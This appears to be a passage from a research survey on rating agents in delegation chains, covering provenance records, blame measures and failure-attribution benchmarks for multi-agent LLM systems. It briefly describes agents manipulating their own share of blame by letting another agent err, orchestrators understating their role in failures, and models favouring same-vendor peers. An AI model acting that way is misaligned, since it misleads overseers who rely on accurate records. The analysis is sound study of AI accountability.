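Afanador Leon and Oren recommend the coalition methods as a second-best option that uses the resource more efficiently. The case for this is weak on trees, where DIG and the coalition methods ran out of the resource at about the same time and DIG had earned over a fifth more. Even DID earned more than the coalition methods there, despite succeeding less often. Afanador Leon and Oren also say that DIG's rewards weren't credibly different from those of the coalition methods. But on random networks, their interval for the difference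 between DIG and Myerson runs from about −1,400 to 1,500 in a game worth at most 1,000, which is too wide to show that the two methods are equally good.

The budget had a much clearer effect on DID. Its success rate was 0.958 on trees and 0.974 on random networks in the earlier experiment, but 0.827 and 0.794 in this one. DIG's success rate fell much less. Other settings changed too, but the drop suggests that a ranking based on exploration without a budget may not hold when each attempt uses up part of one.

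### Payoffs the models leave out

Even with a budget, these models have no prices. A delegatee can't charge more for harder work, b can't profit by hiring a cheap executor, and nobody pays compensation for a failure. Afanador and colleagues suggest borrowing from principal-agent theory, which studies how to pay someone whose interests differ from yours. Oren points to the same theory for future work on delegation costs.

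Payments would also make the first delegator's problem harder. In the example with $10 fees, a could predict b's choice because it knew what d and e charged. If b keeps those prices private, a has to infer them from b's behaviour, and it can learn little from a single failure, because b may have chosen d to save money or chosen e and been unlucky.

In each run, all the agents followed the same algorithm and none had a reason to prefer a worse executor, so the experiments didn't test this kind of conflict. They show that DIG can learn quickly when all the agents benefit from success, but not how it would perform with an intermediary that earns more by using d.

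## Weighting past results by who did the work

Even if b earns more by using d, agent a may not need to work out b's motives, because it can look at who did each past task. Suppose b has split 100 tasks evenly between d and e, and its naive rating across all of them is 0.549. About 10 of d's 50 tasks succeeded, which gives a beta rating of 0.21, and about 45 of e's 50 succeeded, which gives 0.88. If a knows that b will use d for the next task, it should expect a success rate of about 0.21.

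The agents that performed each part of a task make up its *delegation context*. Miles and Griffiths proposed giving a past result less weight when its context no longer applies, as did Barakat, Taylor and colleagues (2015) in *Context-Driven Assessment of Provider Reputation in Composite Provision Scenarios*. Both methods need the context of the next task as well as those of past tasks. If agent a doesn't know which executor b will use, it can only average 0.21 and 0.88, which gives 0.55 again.

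### Storing each task as a graph

Miles and Griffiths store every task as a provenance record, a structured log of who did what, with which inputs, in producing a result. They use PROV, a format that the web standards body W3C published in 2013. A PROV record is a graph with three kinds of node:

- *entities*, which are things such as a document, a request or a parcel
- *activities*, which use existing entities and generate new ones
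- *agents*, the people, organisations or programs responsible for activities.

Links between the nodes have names such as "used", "wasGeneratedBy" and "wasAssociatedWith", and they point backwards, from a result to whatever it came from. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013), which Miles co-edited, gives the example of a blogger who spots an apparent error in a newspaper's chart of crime statistics. She follows the links back and finds the government data behind the chart, the two steps that turned the data into a picture, and Derek, who carried out both steps for a company called Chart Generators Inc. Nodes can also carry attributes, such as an image's resolution, and links can carry timestamps.

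In Miles and Griffiths' design, a client that wants a service asks a program called an *assessor* to recommend a provider. The assessor first searches the records held by the client and its acquaintances, works out how well each past task went and adjusts the weights. It can judge timeliness by subtracting the time of the request from the time of the result, and quality by reading an attribute of the product. Some judgements use much more of the graph. To decide whether a garment is sustainable, for example, the assessor has to look up the cotton, dye and fasteners.

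In Miles and Griffiths' method, the assessor calculates a rating only when someone asks for one, using all the records available at the time. A booking from last year can therefore lose most of its weight if Bob has since changed his subcontractor. In Burnett and Oren's schemes, by contrast, Alice adds a fraction to Bob's failure count after a bad booking, and the fraction stays there.

Records of this kind are now practical for AI agents. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) extended PROV in *PROV-AGENT* to cover prompts, language model calls and the tools that agents run. They applied it to a metal 3D-printing project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in which an AI agent makes a decision for each layer, and each decision affects the next. Someone who finds a bad layer can trace it to the prompt and sensor data behind the decision. The example has only one decision-making agent, although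 the format allows several.

### The unreliable subcontractor

The assessor looks for *mitigating circumstances*, reasons to think that a past result is a poor guide to the next one. Miles and Griffiths describe each kind of circumstance as a pattern that a program can search for in the graph. Their pattern for an unreliable subcontractor fits the hotel example if Alice is the client, Bob the provider and Charlie the subcontractor:

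1. Alice sends a request, and Bob starts an activity that uses it.
2. Bob's activity generates a second request, and Charlie starts an activity that uses that one.
3. Charlie's activity generates a result, which Bob's activity uses.
4. Bob's activity generates the final result, which goes to Alice.

A match shows that Bob relied on Charlie, but Charlie may have done his part well. Miles and Griffiths therefore add two tests of whether Charlie was the likely cause, and a failure has to pass at least one of them. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provenance for AI agents, similarly distinguishes what influenced a decision from what justified it.

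The *shared-defect test* checks whether the flaw in the final result was already present in Charlie's result. If a company's new website looks poor because its pictures are blurry, and the subcontractor's pictures have the attribute "resolution = low", the subcontractor probably caused the problem.

The *delay test* is for results that arrive late. It is met when the whole task took longer than a reasonable limit X and Bob waited for Charlie longer than Y, a significant portion of X. Suppose X is 60 minutes and Y is 45. If Alice waited 90 minutes and Bob spent 70 of them waiting for Charlie, the test points to Charlie.

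Both tests can identify the wrong agent as the cause. If Bob gives Charlie the wrong dates, Charlie's booking and the final booking will share a defect that Bob caused, because both will be for the wrong week. A stricter pattern could check Bob's request, which is in the graph. The delay test can identify the wrong agent when both are slow. If Alice waited 100 minutes and Charlie accounted for 46 of them, the test still identifies Charlie, even though Bob accounted for the other 54.

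The last condition is that Bob no longer uses Charlie. The assessor can infer this from Bob's recent records or from an advertisement in which Bob names his current subcontractors. If Bob still uses Charlie, the failure keeps its full weight, because it could easily happen again.

When a failure meets all the conditions, its weight in FIRE's weighted mean becomes m, which reflects how convincing the excuse is. Miles and Griffiths say that m should depend on how much the subcontractor contributed to the service. Each client could choose its own value, but Miles and Griffiths use one value per pattern for simplicity.

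The same search works for good results. If Bob's past successes came from an excellent subcontractor he has since dropped, they should lose weight too. Discounting only his failures would inflate his rating. Suppose Bob had 10 successes and 10 failures with Charlie, for a beta rating of 0.5, and then replaced Charlie. With m at 0.25, discounting only the failures raises Bob's rating to 11/14.5, or 0.76, while discounting the successes as well leaves it at 0.5.

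Miles and Griffiths describe two more patterns. One covers freak events such as floods and volcanic ash, which appear in the graph as agents. If a parcel was dry before the flood and soaked afterwards, the failure gets less weight. The other covers people who performed badly while working for an organisation with a poor culture and have since left it.

The subcontractor pattern covers only one handover. Suppose Debbie caused the bad booking and Charlie has since dropped her. The failure still keeps its full weight, because Bob's subcontractor is still Charlie. An assessor could write a longer pattern for this case, and then another for each extra handover.

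### Comparing every part of the job

Barakat, Miles, Griffiths and colleagues handle longer chains by comparing the whole delegation context at once, without trying to work out who caused a failure. A past result, good or bad, counts to the extent that the same providers would do the same parts of the job next time.

Their example is a company that delivers meals it doesn't cook. It passes each order to a supplier, which has other providers cook the food, prepare the packaging and pack the meal. The company then gives the packed meal to a courier. The customer rates the company on delivery time, packaging and portion size, without seeing these steps.

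For each rated attribute a, such as portion size, the relevance of a past order is

relevance = Σ role(c, a) × match(c),

where the sum runs over the parts of the job, c. The match is 1 if the same provider did that part in the past order and will do it next time, 0 if the providers are different, and 0.5 if nobody knows who did it in the past order. The roles add up to 1, so relevance always lies between 0 and 1. To find them, Barakat and colleagues multiply three weights for each part and divide by the total for all the parts.

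The *attribute weight* is 1 if a part of the job can affect the attribute and 0 if it can't. For example, a courier affects delivery time but not how much food is in the box.

The *structure weight* depends on how the parts of a job fit together. Cooking and preparing the packaging happen at the same time, and cooking normally takes much longer, so a slow packaging supplier doesn't delay the order and gets a weight of 0 for delivery time. If a part happens k times in one job, its weight is multiplied by k, because any difference between two providers is repeated k times.

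The *level weight* depends on how far down the hierarchy a part is. Barakat and colleagues suggest weighting all levels equally, giving more weight to lower ones, or counting only the providers at the bottom, who do the actual work. Intermediaries may deserve some weight because they coordinate the work and pass on information. The choice matters most when many providers change. The table shows how relevant a past order is to delivery time. It counts the delivery company's own part once wherever its level has any weight.

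| Level weight | New courier only | All subcontractors new |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| More for lower levels | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Lowest level only | 0.67 | 0 |

Under either option that counts the upper levels, an old order remains somewhat relevant, because the delivery company itself is always the same.

### Three orders and a new courier

Suppose the company has just switched couriers, and a customer wants to know what to expect from the next order. Three past orders have ratings from −1 to +1, as in FIRE. The same cook prepared all three meals and will prepare the next one. Nobody recorded who packed the second order.

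| Order | Packer | Courier | Time rating | Portion rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same as next time | Old | −0.8 | +0.6 |
| 2 | Unknown | Old | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| 3 | Same as next time | New | +0.8 | +0.5 |

Barakat and colleagues count only the lowest level in their experiments. Delivery time then depends on the cook, the packer and the courier, with a role of 1/3 each. The relevance of each order is

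- order 1: (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.67
- order 2: (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.50
- order 3: (1 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 1.

Leaving recency aside, the expected time rating is the mean of the three ratings weighted by relevance:

(0.67 × −0.8 + 0.50 × −0.6 + 1 × 0.8) / (0.67 + 0.50 + 1) = −0.02.

The plain mean is −0.20, so the new courier improves the forecast. Portion size depends only on the cook, so all three orders have a relevance of 1 for that attribute, and the expected portion rating correctly stays at 0.5.

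The improvement in the time rating seems too small, given that the only order with the new courier scored +0.8, because the formula gives the cook, the packer and the courier equal roles. If most of the variation in delivery time comes from the courier, a role of 0.8 for the courier and 0.1 for each of the others would be more realistic, and the forecast would rise to +0.41. Miles and Griffiths' pattern would also raise the forecast, to +0.30 with m at 0.25, if the timestamps showed that the old courier caused both delays. If they showed that the cook was slow, the pattern would leave the two bad orders at full weight, whereas Barakat and colleagues' formula would still discount them.

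A bigger problem appears if order 3 never happened. The new courier has then delivered nothing for this company, and both remaining orders used the old one. Their relevance falls to 0.67 and 0.50, but the weighted mean is −0.71, almost the same as the plain mean of −0.70. Most of the discount cancels out, as with constant position weights in FIRE, and a uniform m has the same flaw.

One fix is to add two imaginary orders with a neutral rating of 0, which is in effect what the beta rating does. The forecast for the next delivery is then −0.26, against −0.35 without relevance weights, and it moves towards 0 as the old orders become less relevant. Barakat, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *A Reputation-based Framework for Honest Provenance Reporting*, use a similar idea. Their final score is

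F × T + (1 − F) × T₀,

where T is the reweighted rating, T₀ is the rating a newcomer would get and F is the confidence in T. However, F falls when a provider withholds its records or seems to have falsified them. It doesn't fall just because the subcontractors are new. A delegator would have to build relevance into F as well.

The assessor counts only this company's orders, so none of these formulas uses the new courier's work for other companies, even if it has delivered thousands of meals for them. Oren's route-based rules would count that work, because they rate each executor on everything it has done. Combining the two approaches seems worthwhile when a subcontractor is new to the intermediary but well known elsewhere.

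### Deciding whether an agent is still the same

The match values assume that a provider with the same name will perform the same way. With AI agents, that assumption can suddenly fail, because an operator can replace the underlying model without changing the agent's name. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, proposes a strict rule under which agents would publish their model version, and any change of version would cancel the earlier evidence and require the agent to prove itself again.

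This amounts to a match of 0 for every task the old version did. That is sensible for a risky task but may be wasteful after a minor update, since it would discard a thousand good results along with a few bad ones. Agents would also need to publish better descriptions of themselves. According to Mittal, the descriptions they now publish under the two main protocols, MCP and A2A, explain how to call an agent but have no field for the evidence behind its claimed skills or for when that evidence expires.

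The opposite error is also possible, since a match of 0 can be too low. Two agents with different names may run on the same model with similar prompts, and Mittal points out that such agents tend to fail on the same inputs. If an intermediary swaps one for the other, the intermediary's old results are still informative. Barakat and colleagues (2021) could account for this because they replace the three match values with a degree of similarity between the old and new circumstances, but they don't specify how to calculate it for subcontractors.

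### A bad choice is also evidence

Miles and Griffiths call their method "richer" than Burnett and Oren's, which discounts by position in the chain. It does use more information, since position weights give Bob the same share of the blame whether he still uses Charlie or dropped him the next day.

Discounting Charlie's failures also discards evidence about Bob's judgement in choosing him. Miles and Griffiths concede this in a footnote but leave it out of their model.

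This could be a serious omission for an intermediary that changes subcontractors often. Suppose a delivery company has given three couriers ten orders each, and each delivered only four on time. The company has just hired a fourth. If lateness depends only on the courier and old couriers get a match of 0, none of the 30 orders count and the company gets the same 0.5 rating as a newcomer. Its naive beta rating would be 13/32, or 0.41, which is probably a better forecast for the fourth courier. A company with a poor record could improve its rating by switching couriers regularly.

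Recent tests of AI agents support the idea that choosing a delegatee is a skill in itself. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let 11 language models hand parts of a task to one another and measured how often a model chose the peer with the best earlier results on the skill required. Models that knew only their peers' names did so 14.2 per cent of the time, and those that could look up performance statistics on demand did so 29.5 per cent of the time. Models also favoured peers from their own vendor, choosing them 1.5 to 3.7 times as often as chance would predict. A habit like that would persist after an agent changed subcontractors, so its results from before the change would still be evidence about its next choice.

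Better choices didn't noticeably improve average results in these tests, perhaps because the models rarely delegated. Gao and colleagues estimate that perfect delegation would have raised scores by 15 to 31 percentage points, but they present this as an optimistic upper limit. The large effect of the lookup tool suggests that a bad choice may reflect poor information more than poor judgement, and the information available to an agent can change.

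Delegators could rate an agent's delegation choices separately from the results. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *MS-Eval* for agents that hand work to specialised sub-agents. For each of 166 tasks, they wrote a plan showing whether to delegate and to which kinds of sub-agent. If the plan calls for four handovers and an agent makes five, three of which match, then 60 per cent of its handovers were right and it covered 75 per cent of the plan. The F1 score, the usual way to combine these two figures, is 0.67. They multiply the benefit of delegating by this score, so an agent can't get full credit for a good outcome that followed from poor choices. Most delegators won't have an ideal plan, but they could check whether an intermediary passed over a subcontractor with a clearly better record at the time.

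A simpler remedy is to give every old result a minimum weight above zero. If the delivery company's 30 orders each kept a weight of 0.25, its rating would be 4/9.5, or 0.42, close to the naive rating. Barakat and colleagues' formula already does something like this by giving weight to the upper levels of the hierarchy. But a fixed minimum treats all changes of subcontractor alike. A company that drops a bad courier after two late orders has shown better judgement than one that waits for fifty, and a delegator could learn that from the dates in the provenance record.

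## Tracing a failure to the agent that caused it

Suppose Alice wants a hotel for the second week of June, but Bob writes the third week in his request to Charlie. Charlie passes the request to Debbie, who books a good room for the third week. Charlie also has Alice's original message and is supposed to check the booking against it, but he doesn't. A provenance record could contain all of this, yet Miles and Griffiths' shared-defect test would still point to Charlie, and position weights would not depend on who made which mistake.

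The alternative is to work out the cause of each failure separately. The usual tool is a *counterfactual test* of whether the task would have succeeded if a given agent had acted correctly and the others had responded as they normally would. If Bob had requested the right week, Debbie would have booked it, so his mistake was a cause. If Charlie had compared the booking with Alice's message, he could have had it changed in time, so his omission was a cause too. Debbie made no mistake, although the increasing weights would have given her half the blame.

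The test has to let the other agents' actions change in response to Bob's. If it kept Debbie's booking fixed, the room would be for the wrong week no matter what Bob had written, and Bob would escape blame. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) defines a measure of how much of an action's effect reaches the outcome through other agents. All of Bob's effect reaches it that way, since he never contacts the hotel himself.

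### Dividing the blame for one booking

The simple test fails when two mistakes are each enough to ruin the trip. Suppose Bob writes the wrong week and Debbie picks a hotel that has closed. Charlie has no copy of Alice's message this time and can't catch either mistake. Correcting either mistake alone still leaves Alice without a room, so the test clears both Bob and Debbie.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with this by allowing other changes first. They count the smallest number of changes, k, that would make the outcome depend on the agent, and define its *degree of responsibility* as

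1 / (k + 1).

An agent that isn't a cause has a degree of responsibility of zero. In the example of an election won 11–0, five other votes would have to change before any one vote could decide the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In the closed-hotel case, the outcome depends on Bob only after Debbie's mistake has been corrected, and vice versa, so k is 1 and each has a degree of 1/2.

The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, can divide blame for a failure among agents. An investigator puts the agents in some order, corrects them one at a time, and notes how much each correction adds to the chance of success. An agent's share of the blame is its average contribution over every possible order. In the case of the missed check, correcting either Bob or Charlie is enough for the task to succeed. Each comes before the other in three of the six possible orders of the three agents,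 so each gets half the blame.

| Measure | Wrong week and missed check | Wrong week and closed hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual test | Bob 1, Charlie 1 | Bob 0, Debbie 0 |
| Degree of responsibility | Bob 1, Charlie 1 | Bob 1/2, Debbie 1/2 |
| Shapley value | Bob 1/2, Charlie 1/2 | Bob 1/2, Debbie 1/2 |

The third agent gets zero in either case. The Shapley shares add up to one failure, but they are the same in both columns, even though Alice needs only one of the two agents to improve in the first case and needs both to improve in the second. The degree of responsibility reflects that difference, but its total varies from case to case.

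It also gives an agent that realises it has made a mistake an incentive to let another agent make one. If Bob has sent the wrong week, a second fatal mistake by Debbie would cut his degree of responsibility from 1 to 1/2. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, argue that a method should account for an agent's ability to manipulate its own share of responsibility.

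These numbers don't depend on what the agents knew, so Chockler and Halpern define a separate *degree of blame*, which is the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected before it acted. In their example, one marksman in a firing squad of ten has live bullets without knowing it. Only he is responsible for the death, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. If Charlie knows that Bob gets the week wrong 30 per cent of the time, his degree of blame for skipping the check is 0.3, ignoring Debbie's own mistakes. Chockler and Halpern add that what an agent should have known may matter more than what it did know. Under that standard, Charlie would not escape blame by failing to find out how careless Bob is.

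### Blame for the way agents usually behave

A delegator choosing whom to use next will care more about habits than about one booking. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) divides blame for the gap between how well a group of agents performs on average and how well it could perform. Each agent has a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. For any subset S of the agents, Δ(S) is the improvement if those agents behaved as well as possible and the rest kept their current policies.

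Suppose Bob gets the week wrong in 30 per cent of his requests. Charlie never checks, though a check would catch every wrong week, and Debbie botches 10 per cent of bookings whatever the dates. Alice then gets a good booking 0.7 × 0.9 = 63 per cent of the time, and the three agents together lose 37 percentage points. The improvements are

- 27 points from correcting Bob, Charlie or both
- 7 points from correcting Debbie alone
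- 37 points from correcting Debbie together with either or both of the others.

In this setting agent i's Shapley value is

βᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [Δ(S with i) − Δ(S)],

where the sum runs over every subset S that leaves i out and n is the number of agents. For Bob, the empty subset contributes 27/3 = 9 points and the subset containing only Debbie contributes (37 − 7)/6 = 5. The other two subsets include Charlie and contribute nothing, so Bob's share is 14 points.

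Triantafyllou and colleagues compare this with several other methods. *Marginal contribution* is the improvement from correcting one agent alone. The *Banzhaf index* gives every subset the same weight. *Average participation*, their own proposal, divides the improvement available from each subset among the members whose behaviour makes a difference somewhere, then averages over the subsets.

| Method | Bob | Charlie | Debbie | Total |
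|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 27 | 27 | 7 | 61 |
| Banzhaf index | 14.25 | 14.25 | 9.25 | 37.75 |
| Shapley value | 14 | 14 | 9 | 37 |
| Average participation | 10.2 | 10.2 | 8.0 | 28.4 |

Only the Shapley value gives shares that add up to exactly the 37 points the group lost. Its weakness is that an agent can behave better and get more blame, so an executor that adapts sensibly to a careless intermediary would lose standing. Suppose Bob always writes vague requests. Debbie can use a booking tool, which works every time with clear requests but only 40 per cent of the time with vague ones, or she can book by hand, which works 60 per cent of the time with clear requests and 50 per cent with vague ones. Since Bob is vague, she should book by hand. But switching from the tool raises her Shapley share from 5 points to 20, because she could no longer take full advantage of a clear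 request if Bob wrote one.

Average participation lowers her blame from 13.3 points to 8.3 in the same example, but it doesn't assign blame for all of the lost performance. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can meet all four of these conditions: assigning all the blame, treating equal contributors equally, sparing agents that make no difference, and never penalising an improvement.

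When agents' policies had to be estimated in simulations, Shapley values calculated from a single best estimate typically gave an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty about the policies. A cautious version of the method gives each agent the lowest blame consistent with the evidence. It never over-blames anyone, but it assigns less blame in total as the uncertainty grows.

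### Finding the cause in a log

These methods need a model of what every agent would have done. For AI agents built on language models, there is usually only a log of messages, tool calls and results. *Failure attribution* means using that log to identify the agent, and if possible the step, that caused a failed result. Shaokun Zhang and colleagues introduced the standard benchmark, Who&When, in 2025. It has 184 failed runs, which *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) breaks down into 126 from automatically generated systems and 58 from hand-crafted ones. Each run is labelled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. Early results were poor. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives the original step-level accuracies as 25.5 and 8.8 per cent on the two parts of the benchmark.

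Several of the best recent methods first work out how information moved between steps. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to link each step to the earlier ones it used, look for suspicious steps and follow their effects forward. In one run, a web-browsing agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16, a second agent left *Demon Slayer* out of the comparison, although the table listed it, so the final count was five films instead of six. The method correctly identified the second agent as the cause.

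*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) examines the handovers between agents. For each important handover, a model judges whether the receiving agent introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one. An intermediary's record needs this distinction. Adding these judgements to the map of information flow raised step-level accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on the four sets of runs tested.

Both teams also used Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark whose labels don't depend on anyone's reading of a log. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's makers took successful runs, injected an error and kept only the runs that then failed. The table shows agent-level accuracy (the share of verdicts that name the right agent) and step-level accuracy (the share that name the exact step).

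| Test | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, all 184 runs | DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When, automatically generated | BLADE | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Who&When, hand-crafted | BLADE | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Who&When Pro, text sample | DeFA | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Who&When Pro, Magentic-One runs | BLADE | 84.0% | 80.9% |

DeFA's figures are for the best of three language models, and its 85.4 per cent comes from only 89 runs. On all of Who&When, BLADE's results work out at 64 per cent for the agent and 47 per cent for the step. DeFA scores higher, but the two used different underlying models. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports gains in step-level accuracy of 3.45 and 4.40 points on the two parts of Who&When over the earlier methods tested.

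The gap between natural and injected failures is larger than any of these differences. The hand-crafted runs and the last row of the table both involve Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs several specialists. On these runs, BLADE found the right agent in 58.6 per cent of the natural failures and 84.0 per cent of the injected ones. The tasks differ too, but an injected error is probably easier to find because the rest of the run was good enough to succeed. In 636 of 811 Magentic-One runs, Guo and colleagues could identify the injected step by comparing the messages with the orchestrator's own record of its instructions, so they removed that record before testing. The lower figures are more useful for planning how to delegate.

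### Why the checker keeps a clean record

Who&When also uses the counterfactual test. It defines the decisive error as one whose correction would have made the run succeed, with earlier steps unchanged and later ones adjusted accordingly. If several steps qualify, it labels the earliest one as decisive.

That tie-break has a large effect in a delegation chain. Bob's wrong week comes before Charlie's missed check, so Bob is blamed for the whole failure. In 100 typical bookings, 27 fail only because of the wrong week and are blamed on Bob, while 7 are blamed on Debbie. Another 3 have both a wrong week and a botched booking, so correcting only one of these errors would not have saved the trip. Charlie is blamed for none of the failures, although the Shapley value gives him and Bob equal blame.

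The same thing will happen to almost any checker, because a missed check matters only if there was already a mistake to catch, and correcting that mistake would usually have saved the task too. Yet missing and faulty checks are common. In 2025, Cemri and colleagues developed a taxonomy of 14 kinds of failure in multi-agent systems, divided into three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports each group's share of failures from an analysis of over 200 runs: 42 per cent were problems with the specification, 37 per cent were misalignment between agents and 21 per cent were problems with verification. The last group includes stopping too early, not checking the output and approving a wrong output.

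Failures in the specification group, such as an ambiguous prompt or a badly defined role, may be the fault of whoever designed the system or wrote the task. A tracer that has to name an agent in the log will name one anyway, and if Alice's own message was unclear, it will probably name Bob.

Delegation also produces failures that leave little trace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that keep their information private and lists "undiscovered capability" as a kind of failure with no equivalent in Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy. If Bob never learns that a better booking agent exists, no step in the log looks wrong. For search and recommendation tasks, *AgentWebBench* (2026) gets around this by attributing the failure to the asking agent if it never contacts any agent that holds a relevant document, and otherwise to the agents it contacted. This rule takes little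 effort to apply and catches bad choices of delegatee, but only a benchmark's designers know for certain who held the right document.

Some researchers doubt that one label per failure makes sense. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 289 expert-labelled runs that allows for several perspectives on the same failure. Allowing several perspectives would fit the case of Bob and Charlie better, and it would also mean that some of the "wrong" verdicts in the accuracy tables are defensible.

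### Turning verdicts into ratings

A simple way to use verdicts is to count each failure against the agent the tracer names and record a success for every other agent that took part. After 100 bookings, Bob would have 27 failures and a beta rating of 74/102, or 0.73. Debbie's rating would be 0.92 and Charlie's 0.99.

These ratings measure how often each agent avoids blame, so 0.73 isn't Alice's chance of getting a good booking through Bob. To forecast that, she has to count all the failures in the chain, including the 3 not attributed to any agent. The total is 27 + 7 + 3 = 37, which leaves the 63 per cent success rate that Bob's naive record would have shown. As long as the chain stays the same, tracing doesn't improve the forecast. Tracing is useful for showing which agent to replace or retrain, but here it is misleading even with perfect verdicts. Getting Charlie to do his checks would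 raise the success rate to 90 per cent, but his rating suggests that he has almost nothing to improve.

Wrong verdicts distort agents' records in a second way. Suppose an AI orchestrator, a coder and a searcher all take part in the same 100 tasks, of which 40 fail. The orchestrator causes 10 of the failures, the coder 30 and the searcher none. The tracer names the right agent 70 per cent of the time, close to DeFA's result on natural failures. The table shows the average number of failures charged to each agent, depending on how the wrong verdicts are spread among the agents.

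| Agent | Actually caused | Errors spread evenly | Errors favour blaming the orchestrator | Errors favour blaming executors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 10 | 11.5 | 16 | 7 |
| Coder | 30 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Searcher | 0 | 6 | 1.5 | 10.5 |

When the tracer's errors are spread evenly, the agents' failure counts move closer together. The searcher is blamed for 6 failures it didn't cause, and the coder's count is 7.5 lower than the number it did cause. With n agents and a tracer of accuracy q, the difference between any two agents' counts shrinks to (nq − 1)/(n − 1) of its true size, which is 55 per cent here. The agents stay in the right order as long as q is above 1/n, but a longer record won't correct the shrinkage. After 10,000 tasks, the searcher would still be blamed for about 600 failures.

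If the errors are biased in one direction, the agents' ranking can change too. In the last column, the blameless searcher has a worse record than the orchestrator. The tracer is 70 per cent accurate in all three cases, so a delegator can't tell from accuracy alone which distortion to expect.

Published scores don't seem to break the errors down by role, but there are reasons to expect tracers to wrongly blame both executors and orchestrators. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that language models used as judges often confuse symptoms with causes. Symptoms come later, so in a simple chain this shifts blame from the intermediary that wrote a bad instruction to the executor that followed it. But in many AI teams the orchestrator also returns the final answer, where a specialist's mistake becomes visible, so the same confusion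 would shift blame to the orchestrator. Liao and colleagues add explicit rules to separate the author of a plan from the agent that carried it out, which suggests that telling the two apart is a common problem.

How often each role fails also matters. If executors cause most of the failures, more failures can be wrongly attributed to the orchestrator than to the executors. For example, in a chain with only an orchestrator and an executor, the orchestrator might cause 5 failures in 100 tasks and the executor 30. If attribution is 70 per cent accurate, the orchestrator would be blamed for 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 30 = 12.5 failures, two and a half times the number it caused, while the executor would be blamed for 22.5 instead of 30.

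A delegator can correct for this if it knows the tracer's error rates. In the evenly spread case, subtracting the 6 failures that any blameless agent would be assigned and dividing by 0.55 recovers the true counts of 10, 30 and 0. But the division magnifies random variation by a factor of about 1.8. The obvious way to measure the error rates is to inject known faults, which would overstate the tracer's accuracy. If those tests suggest an accuracy of 85 per cent when the real figure is 70, the corrected record still attributes about 4 failures to the searcher, which caused none.

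An orchestrator that investigates its own team's failures may understate its own role in them, even if it is trying to be accurate. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) describes a bias in language models similar to one that psychologists find in people, who tend to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's on character.

### Running the task again

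Most of the methods in the accuracy table identify the responsible agent by reading the record of the failed task. DeFA and the system by Liao and colleagues ask a language model to judge whether a correction would have made the task succeed, without testing the correction. Re-running the task from the disputed step would provide more direct evidence.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reruns an agent's step under the same policy and measures how much the results change. This works well for finding an unlucky choice, but less well for finding a consistent mistake. If Bob misreads Alice's dates every time, rerunning the step produces the same wrong week and no change in the result. Replacing the step with a correct one avoids this problem, but someone has to supply the correct step. *ReplayRCA* (2026) also points out that the step whose replacement fixes the run may not be where things first went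 wrong. For example, Charlie's check would have saved the trip, but Bob's request would still have been wrong.

The number of runs required is a serious obstacle. An exact Shapley value for three agents requires success rates for 8 combinations of corrected and uncorrected agents. At 20 runs per combination, explaining one failure takes 160 runs. A manager and eight coders, as in the teams studied by Srinivasan and colleagues, would require 512 combinations and 10,240 runs. Sampling only some of the orders reduces the number of runs, and *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses a tree search to reduce the computation in a related method.

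Some tasks can't be repeated at all. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) lists hidden state, irreversible operations and changing external services as limits on replay. By the time Alice complains, the hotel may be full for both weeks, and Debbie's owner may not want to run her again for the sake of Bob's rating.

Using replay to create training data takes less computation than replaying every new failure. *AgenTracer* uses replay and injected faults to label failed runs, then trains a small model to find the cause from the log alone. On Who&When, the model beat much larger ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, by up to 18 percentage points. The replays run once, before any delegator needs a diagnosis, but the trained model can still be wrong about a new failure.

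### Successes that nobody traces

The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) defines failure attribution as a function that returns an agent and a step when a run fails, and nothing when it succeeds. This suits engineers looking for bugs, but it is a poor basis for an agent's record because it leaves out mistakes that someone else corrected in a successful run.

Suppose Charlie starts doing his checks and catches 27 of the 30 wrong weeks that Bob sends in every 100 requests. Leaving Debbie's mistakes aside, 3 bookings fail. The tracer correctly attributes those 3 to Bob, whose rating is now 98/102, or 0.96, even though he is as careless as before. Charlie's rating is 0.99, the same as when he checked nothing. A delegator using these ratings to decide whom to keep would have little reason to value Charlie, and if it replaced him with someone who doesn't check, failures would rise from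 3 in 100 to 30.

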